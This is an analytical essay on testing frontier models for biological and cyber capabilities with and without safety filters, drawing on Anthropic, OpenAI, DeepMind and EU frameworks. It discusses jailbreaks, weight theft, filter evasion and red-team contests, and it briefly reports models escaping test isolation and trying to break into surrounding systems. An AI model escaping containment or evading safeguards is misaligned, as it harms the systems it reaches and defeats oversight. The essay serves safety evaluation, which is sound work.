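A filtered test can still show whether a model has crossed the threshold if the lower and upper bounds on its score fall on the same side of it. A model that solves 60 tasks without help from a fallback model has crossed it, and one that solves 20 and is blocked on 10 others has not.

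The model's own refusals can also hide an ability, and someone with the weights could train the model not to refuse. A threshold test therefore needs a model that runs without filters and doesn't refuse.

### How people could reach the unfiltered model

This matters mainly because people who might misuse the model can get around the filter in several ways.

Someone could steal a model's weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance through theft, but it doesn't believe such states currently prioritize this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove both the safeguards trained into it and those around it.

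The filter could also fail if an attacker finds a new jailbreak or an engineer switches it off by accident. Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Testers can estimate the chance of a failure by attacking the filter, but they need the unfiltered model to estimate how much harm a failure could do.

Some customers have permission to use a model without certain filters. Mythos 5's security partners, for example, use it without the cybersecurity filters, and anyone who broke into a partner's account would have the same access.

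Employees use models before release, often before the company has finished building the filters. The danger may then come from the model itself rather than a malicious user. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models running with reduced safeguards in the company's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

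A final reason to test the unfiltered model is that companies loosen their filters, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and for everyday biology in August. Before a company lets more requests through, it needs to know what the model could do for the people who send them, and it can't learn that from scores measured behind the old filter. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by applying again when a significant change in how the company offers a model makes the earlier assessment outdated.

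### Anthropic's judgments on Mythos 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. The main barrier to developing them is currently a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the place of those experts, so that a well-funded team could do the work without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

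Anthropic ran its biological and chemical tests on Mythos 5 or on an earlier helpful-only version, and not on Fable 5 with its filters.

#### Known weapons

The automated tests for CB-1 gave mixed results:

| Test | Mythos 5's result | Result Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.221, the average for human experts |
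| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | 2 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

Mythos 5 reached the notable level on two of the four. Anthropic doesn't take the 0.77 score as a sign that Mythos 5 is less capable than earlier models, because its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earn points under the marking scheme.

Anthropic also ran trials with people to measure uplift, the increase in what someone can accomplish with the model. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists who worked with the model showed significant uplift over three who had only the internet. In the biology trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

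Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 crosses the CB-1 threshold, and it treats the model as having crossed it unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. A filtered test could undermine this cautious default. If a strict biology filter had blocked all four automated tests, Mythos 5 would have scored zero on each, and a careless reader could have mistaken those scores for compelling evidence that the model was below the threshold.

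Fallback would have hidden the problem differently. Opus 4.8 scores 0.47 on the virology questions with images, more than twice the experts' average. If Opus had answered all of them in place of Fable 5, the result would have been notable, but it would not have shown the improvement to 0.56.

#### New weapons

The decision on CB-2 was much closer. Besides the rice exercise, the evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold included two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The tasks used unpublished data that the model couldn't have memorised.

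In one of them, the model used measurements of some RNA sequences to predict how well others would work and to design new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5's average result was above the 75th percentile of that group for design and above the 90th for prediction.

The other task was to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the highest median score of any model tested. It also did well when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, which made the other models perform worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

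Anthropic judged that the model falls short of CB-2 because of two weaknesses. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgment. It sometimes carried out a plan despite noticing a flaw in it, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise overly optimistic timelines and designs.

Anthropic discounted the good scores too, because AI models tend to do less well in real work than on neatly defined tests, and because getting the best scientific work out of Mythos 5 still takes a lot of expertise.

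This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, and the reviewers used their own judgment to decide what counted as "new". Someone who expected a smaller gap between tests and real work could conclude from the same evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself places the model near the threshold and thinks it may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. It rates the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

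Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but the model came so close that Anthropic put new biology filters on Fable 5. Tests of Fable 5 with those filters already in place could not have shown how close the model was.

#### Cybersecurity

Anthropic's general reason for testing Mythos 5 is that its results reflect "the model's underlying capabilities", whereas Fable 5's results match what an ordinary user gets. The difference is especially large in cybersecurity, where Fable 5 passes most of the work to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had reported only Fable 5's results there, readers would have learned mainly about Opus 4.8, an older model whose abilities they already knew.

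### What the frameworks require

The current version of OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release.

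OpenAI wants its capability tests to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model. It therefore uses the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, even if it has to make that version just for testing. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better ways to use the same model.

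OpenAI assesses safeguards separately from capabilities. One report covers what the model can do. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report covers how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. An internal safety group then advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model.

The current version of Google DeepMind's framework, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. It defines thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google DeepMind first assesses the inherent risk, meaning the risk without appropriate protections, then adds protections and assesses the residual risk.

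Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't state that it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, but its definitions suggest that it should. It counts safety training among its protections, so its inherent risk assessment, which tests what the model can do without protections, should exclude trained refusals too. An explicit rule would be better, because Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches no threshold acceptable to release without further steps. If refusals lower the score, a model could therefore be released with too little protection.

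Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. They also agree to test whether their safeguards work and how easily people can get around them. The code provides for independent evaluators to access the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

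| Document | Date of version | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | 15 April 2025 | Test a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings | Separate report on the safeguards and the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 17 April 2026 | Assess the inherent risk; no stated rule on refusals | Assess the residual risk, with a written safety argument for the higher thresholds |
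| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Match what a realistic attacker could draw out of the model | Test how well the safeguards work and whether people can get round them |

All three documents separate what a model can do from how well its protections work. They differ mainly in how explicitly they deal with the model's own refusals.

Google DeepMind makes an exception for thresholds about speeding up AI research. Outsiders may try harder than Google to get a model to help with weapons, so the company aims to be conservative when it tests for that ability. But it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to use AI for AI research, so it may also judge the AI research thresholds by how much its own research has sped up.

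#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that Fable 5's filter had blocked almost completely. Because Astra's training data might have included solutions to the published test, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

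OpenAI notes that its published results came from Daybreak Blue, its lower tier of vetted access, not the default system. GPT-5.6 Sol had still refused most advanced security requests at that tier, so a low score for Astra would have been hard to interpret. But a model that lacked the ability couldn't have gotten a perfect score.

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections the company had added, including training to resist jailbreaks and a monitor for unauthorised actions. OpenAI judged that these protections reduced the risk enough for release, but they didn't change its rating of what the model could do.

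### The 2025 case for publishing both results

Companies haven't always published test results from both before and after adding safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared what the main developers had disclosed. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only results from before adding safety measures for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google had reported only results from after adding them for Gemini 1.5.

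The researchers, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argued that a model might pass a safety test only because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, in which case the test doesn't show whether the same safeguards would restrain a stronger successor. They also argued that good results with safeguards on don't show how much harm could follow if someone got round them.

To illustrate this, they tested four models that have since been replaced. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, whose questions cover potentially dangerous chemistry but are mild enough not to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

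| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The o1 row shows why both columns are useful, since o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance alone but as dangerous as GPT-4o on knowledge alone. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through an API as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, because a thief could train the model to stop refusing while keeping its knowledge. They considered GPT-4o a serious concern because it was both knowledgeable and compliant.

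These conclusions depend on cutoffs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which the researchers chose arbitrarily to show how the method works. They also couldn't test the models without safety measures, so the first column is a stand-in for an unfiltered test. A model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer, so the second column doesn't measure how much useful help an attacker would get.

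The stand-in would probably work less well today, because it relied on questions that filters let through, and Fable 5's original filters often blocked even college chemistry. Outsiders who want to measure dangerous knowledge now have a greater need for the unfiltered access that Bowen and colleagues wanted governments' AI security institutes to have.

### Objections

Threshold tests help a company decide whether to restrict access to a model in the first place, so the fact that most people can't use the unfiltered version is a weak objection to testing it. If only a few vetted partners can use that version, that may well be because an earlier test showed that the company should keep it from everyone else.

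Unfiltered scores can overstate the present risk. Suppose a model could help with 70 of 100 harmful tasks, but attackers get past its filter only once in a thousand attempts. The danger from ordinary customers is then far smaller than the score of 70 suggests. OpenAI said that one of its own results didn't describe normal use for a similar reason. In that test, which ran without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems, instead of doing its assigned task, in 56% of attempts.

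The remedy is to add a second assessment that accounts for the safeguards, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. A high unfiltered score doesn't automatically prevent a release, as Astra shows. The unfiltered result is still needed because the thousand-to-one protection in the example applies only to people who go through the filter, and the figure for someone who has stolen the weights is still 70.

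Overestimating a model's abilities, however, could delay a useful model for months or lead to filters that obstruct legitimate researchers. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But even an unfiltered test will underestimate a model's abilities if the testers are less skilled or less persistent than a real attacker.

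A new release may add little present risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. Google DeepMind takes such models into account when it assesses residual risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in that situation, but only if it announces the change, judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the other company. Both companies need to know how capable their own model is without filters to tell whether the other model is equally capable.

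A company could also skip the test and apply the protections anyway. Anthropic comes close to this for known weapons. When it already has the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. This saves effort and avoids relying on a misleadingly low score. It works less well for a higher threshold such as CB-2, for which Anthropic says it is still developing protections. Filters that block nearly all biology also hinder every biologist who uses the model, and the company needs unfiltered results to judge whether that restriction is justified.

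## What tests of the filtered system can show about risk

Someone who steals Fable 5's weights can run the model without the filters, but most people who might misuse it have only an ordinary account. To learn what those people can get from the model, a company has to test the deployed system with the filters on.

### Where the deployed system is the right thing to test

If someone with a chat subscription asks for ransomware, the immediate risk depends on the reply they get, whichever model or filter produced it. In June, Anthropic tested replies to a large set of harmful requests in seven languages. With its filters and fallback on, Fable 5 avoided helping with the harm 96.94% of the time on the API. In the chat app, where Anthropic adds standing instructions about safety, the figure was 98.51%.

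A general test like this shows little about any one filter. Mythos 5 scored 97.09% on the API without the filters, within the margin of error of Fable 5's score. The scores are probably this close because most of the test's 16 policy areas are outside hacking and biology.

A company also needs to know what a release gives people that they can't already get. An attacker who can get a working program from an older model gains nothing when a new model writes the same program. To find out what the release adds, the company has to compare the new system as deployed with the best deployed system already on the market.

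Filters can make a model less useful to legitimate users, and a refusal rate can miss most of that loss. In the June tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable requests on the API. But with fallback on, a question that Opus 4.8 answers presumably counts as answered, even if the user wanted Fable 5's better answer. A biologist would learn more from running the same tasks on Fable 5 with its fallback and on Opus 4.8 alone than from the refusal rate. Mowshowitz points out that Opus 4.8 stayed available on the same terms as before, so a customer who finds no gain can keep using it.

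### The no-uplift argument

Anthropic used the deployed system to argue that releasing Fable 5 would not help cyberattackers. Its June system card concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. The argument has four steps:

1. Fable 5's classifiers fire consistently on cyberattack work.
2. On most interfaces, the flagged request then passes to Opus 4.8.
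3. Opus 4.8 does the work, so the result is nearly identical to what Opus 4.8 achieves alone.
4. Attackers could already use Opus 4.8, so they gain nothing from Fable 5.

Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 for these reasons, so the third step remains an inference. Anthropic could easily test it directly by running Fable 5 with fallback on and Opus 4.8 behind the filters that Opus 4.8 customers face, then publishing both scores.

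There is strong evidence that the classifiers fired in the tests Anthropic ran. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each flaw in each of two versions of the test, one of which prompts the model to continue if it stops early. The classifiers flagged 407 of the resulting 410 episodes. Anthropic doesn't report how far the model got in the other three, but they are less than 1% of the total.

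The fallback to Opus 4.8 is off by default on the API, and app users can turn it off. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a user who gets no answer from Fable 5 gets less help than Opus 4.8 would have given.

The claim that the result matches Opus 4.8 is less certain, because on ExploitBench Fable 5 did the work for an average of 27 turns before the flag.

### What 27 turns are worth

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, split the making of an exploit into 16 capabilities, grouped in five stages. They tested nine models, including Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Three of the models show how the stages differ:

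| Stage | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 of 41 flaws | 41 | 40 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 24 | 5 |
| Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 12 | 0 |
| Reach memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier that keeps a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the program. Mythos Preview took 63 turns on average to earn its first credit, which was for running the flawed code. It took 139 turns to gain some control inside the sandbox and 206 to reach memory outside it. It was faster on the flaws it went on to exploit fully, but it still needed about 40 turns for the early stages and between 110 and 200 for the complete exploit.

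If Fable 5 works at a similar pace, a flag at turn 27 usually comes before it has earned any credit. Even if it had earned some by then, that progress would be of little use to an attacker. The test gives every model the patch that fixes the flaw, so a model can find the flawed code mostly by reading the patch. Even Haiku 4.5 found it for 40 of the 41 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that showing a bug is reachable doesn't show that an attacker could do harm with it.

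Some episodes could still have run much longer than the average. If nine episodes in ten ended at turn 10 and the tenth ran to turn 180, the average would be 27, and a model of this class may have finished the exploit by turn 180. In Anthropic's launch tests, with Fable 5 set to block instead of falling back, the classifiers kept it from making "any progress" on the company's cyber tests, which is evidence against this possibility. The highest stage that Fable 5 reached before each flag would show whether it finished the exploit in any episode before being flagged.

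A score of zero also leaves out work the model hasn't yet submitted for grading. By turn 27, Fable 5 may have read the patch, worked out the cause of the flaw and written a plan. If fallback is on, Opus 4.8 receives all of this and might get further than it would alone.

Lee and Brumley's results suggest that the head start is small. The weaker models often stalled with many of their 300 turns left, so saving them 27 turns would probably make little difference. A better plan might help more than the saved turns. Anthropic could measure the effect by letting Opus 4.8 continue from the point where the filter stopped Fable 5. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 averages 5.56 of the 16 capabilities on its own and Mythos 5 averages 10.75. If the combined run scored well above 5.56, that would mean Fable 5 gave some uplift.

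### Tests that could reveal uplift

A comparison with Opus 4.8 is informative only on tests where the unfiltered models differ. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. On a test using the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

Suppose Fable 5's filter missed one trial in ten, Fable 5 did as well on those trials as Mythos 5 does on average, and Opus 4.8 completed the rest. The CyberGym score would be 78.7%, too close to Opus's own score to suggest a leak, but the Firefox score would be 16.8%, nearly double Opus's.

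The research group Epoch AI describes a similar problem with early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks then in use, which made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

### A moving baseline

Uplift depends on what else is available to attackers. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw would have given attackers something new before then, but would give them no uplift today because security scanners already detect it. A claim of no uplift therefore needs to include a date and a list of the available alternatives.

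In September, Anthropic repeated the argument for Fable 5.1 in almost the same words, again with Opus 4.8 as the baseline. By then, the filter deliberately let Fable 5.1 search source code for weaknesses without Opus 4.8 taking over. Anthropic reports that the classifiers still fired consistently on all its cyber tests, but those tests require attacks, and a customer may want only a list of flaws.

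Fable 5.1 probably beats Opus 4.8 at finding flaws. On OSS-Fuzz, an Anthropic test on open-source software, Opus 4.8 found at least a crash in 61.5% of targets, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 78.7% of trials. But by September the public also had Opus 5, which scored 79.4% and has filters that allow the same searches. Anthropic had found that Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, though not at identifying them.

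The argument that Fable 5.1 adds little works better if it treats finding flaws and exploiting them separately. The model adds little at finding flaws because Opus 5 is about as good, and it adds little at exploiting them for ordinary users because the filter blocks that work. Comparing it with Opus 4.8 alone obscures the difference between these two reasons.

Anthropic also had to measure added risk in June, after Amazon researchers reported the jailbreak that prompted the US export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws, and all eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

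This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing new, provided the weaker models got no more hints than Fable 5 did. It doesn't show how much the same method could have extracted. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the other models can't.

### Ordinary tests and determined attackers

ExploitBench uses prompts that openly request an exploit. Anthropic notes that its launch tests of the cyber filter involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. The high block rates therefore show how reliably the filter recognises undisguised attacks, and it may still miss attacks that users disguise.

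An attacker can also try many times and needs only one success. On ExploitBench, 0.7% of episodes were not flagged. If each new attempt independently had that chance of avoiding a flag, at least one of 100 attempts would avoid it about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9927¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an episode without a flag may have made no progress. But people learn from each block and change their approach, which a benchmark that sends the same tasks doesn't capture.

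Some safeguards work better against a persistent attacker than a benchmark would suggest. Besides filtering, Anthropic controls access and analyses activity after the fact, which may expose someone who keeps probing the filter. A short automated test doesn't measure the value of either safeguard.

One outside partner tested Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreaks and got no help with harmful single requests about cyberattacks. This result rules out some easy routes for amateurs. It is weaker evidence about experts, because a developer can train its filters against methods that are already public.

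### Positive controls

When a lab tests drinking water for bacteria, it also tests a sample known to contain them. If that sample comes back clean, something is wrong with the test. The contaminated sample is a *positive control*, a case in which a working test should give a positive result.

Anthropic used the same idea when it attacked its own safeguards. It built a set of offensive cyber tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 is more capable than either, so if an attacker can't get it to complete one of these tasks, the likely reason is a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

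An automated attacker then had up to 400 turns to get each model to complete a task. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both behind their normal safeguards. With Fable 5, it succeeded on 5%. Without the older models' results, overly hard tasks or an ineffective attacker could have explained the 5%.

ExploitBench has an even closer control. Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant filters, achieved full code execution on more than half of the 41 flaws, so Fable 5's lack of progress there can't be due to inability.

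The attack test doesn't show how much of the protection came from the filters and how much from the model's own refusals. Running the same attacker against Mythos 5 would help separate the two, because Mythos 5 has the same trained refusals. If the attacker succeeded on 80% of tasks with Mythos 5 and 5% with Fable 5, the filters would account for most of the difference.

Using older models as the control also limits how difficult the tasks can be. Anthropic calls the tasks mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber usage. The greatest danger comes from tasks that only a model of Mythos 5's class can do, and Opus 4.7 can't serve as a control for those. Using Mythos 5 as the control would let testers attack Fable 5 with much harder tasks.

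Human testers supply evidence that automated ones can't, but the value of that evidence depends on the test conditions. A public contest targeting Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's drew about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. The private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale the way a well-equipped criminal group might.

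Outside testers have partially bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't expect perfect protection. It plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most cyber tasks.

The no-uplift argument is therefore convincing for ordinary users of Fable 5, but not for a group prepared to spend weeks trying to get past its safety filters. The added risk from that group depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much more Fable 5 could then help it than the models already available. Estimating that additional help requires testing Fable 5 without the filters.

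### Coverage, versions and platforms

A filter that performs well on one kind of attack may miss another. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley give the model a known flaw and its patch, and they don't grade turning an exploit into a usable weapon or making it reliable on other versions of the software. An attack on a company's network also involves finding a way in and moving between machines. The filter's blocks on ExploitBench can't show whether it would catch those activities.

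In September, Anthropic tested coverage more broadly by measuring the share of harmful examples that each model's safeguards flagged across its categories of cyberattack. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example. This makes an obvious gap less likely, but a perfect score can't show which kinds of attack the filter handles worst. Harder examples from people who didn't help build the filter would be more informative.

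The result also applies only to the version of the filter that was tested. Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier after the Amazon report, so the June results don't apply to the system that returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the new version flagged harmless coding requests more often. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both versions and agreed that the protections were extraordinarily strong. Both versions needed testing because an update that fixes one weakness can introduce another.

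Attackers can choose where to use a model, so the weakest platform matters most. If a filter stops 99% of attacks on four platforms and 60% on a fifth, the average is 91%, but an attacker would use the fifth. A company that wants to claim that a release provides no uplift has to apply the same rules on every platform or test each one separately. Staggered updates, like the one to the biology filter in August, make this harder.

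Evidence from one model's safeguards doesn't transfer perfectly to another's either. The public contest used the same classifier as Fable 5, but the contest's probe read Opus 4.8's activations. A probe trained on one model's activations may catch attacks that a probe trained on another's would miss.

Before retesting its safeguards for Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the automated attack test. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven new ones, improved the isolation of the test environment and ran every model eight times. These changes would make it misleading to compare the new scores with June's 5%, so Anthropic reran Fable 5 on the revised test. It found the two models about equally resistant.

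Each new task needs a positive control, which here means a run on an unfiltered model to show that the task can be completed. The September rerun covered Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, all of which have cyber safeguards. If none of them completed one of the added tasks, the result wouldn't show whether the safeguards had worked or the task was broken. Even after a flawless result, the test needs repeating the next time the model or the filter changes.

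### Matching the test to the risk

A company's own staff or contractors may use a model without the public product's filters. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a configuration mistake let Claude models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards on the released versions, as is standard in such tests. Fable 5's block rate is therefore not evidence about the risk in those incidents.

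Each risk question calls for its own configuration:

| Risk question | Configuration to test | Score needed | Wrong conclusion from the other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight theft:** what could a thief do with the model? | No filters, with trained refusals removed | Capability with the best available tools and prompts | A low filtered score suggests that the stolen model would be harmless |
| **Internal use:** what could go wrong while staff develop and test it? | The model with the safeguards and permissions that staff actually use | Capability, and how often the model takes unauthorised actions | The public product's block rate suggests that filters would stop a dangerous action, even where none are running |
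| **Vetted access:** what can approved customers do, or someone who takes over their account? | The exact access tier, with its remaining filters | Success on the work that the tier permits and on the work it should still block | The public score makes the tier look too weak, while a fully unfiltered score ignores the filters that remain |
| **Ordinary misuse:** what can someone get by simply asking? | The public system on each platform, with its usual fallback | Harmful tasks completed, including work done before a block and by the fallback model | A high unfiltered score suggests that every customer can use the full ability |
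| **Determined misuse:** what can a skilled and persistent attacker get? | The public system under attack, with an unfiltered run as the positive control | The attackers' success rate, the effort they needed and the harm a success would allow | A high block rate on an ordinary benchmark suggests that attackers will fail too |
| **Added risk of a release:** what can people do that they couldn't do before? | The new public system and the best existing ones, on the same tasks | The difference in harmful tasks completed, for both ordinary users and attackers | An unfiltered score counts abilities that the filters withhold or that people can already get elsewhere |
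| **Usefulness to researchers:** does the model help with legitimate work? | The system under the researcher's own access terms, on the researcher's own tasks | Tasks completed, with blocks and fallback answers counted separately | A high unfiltered score promises help that the filters may withhold |
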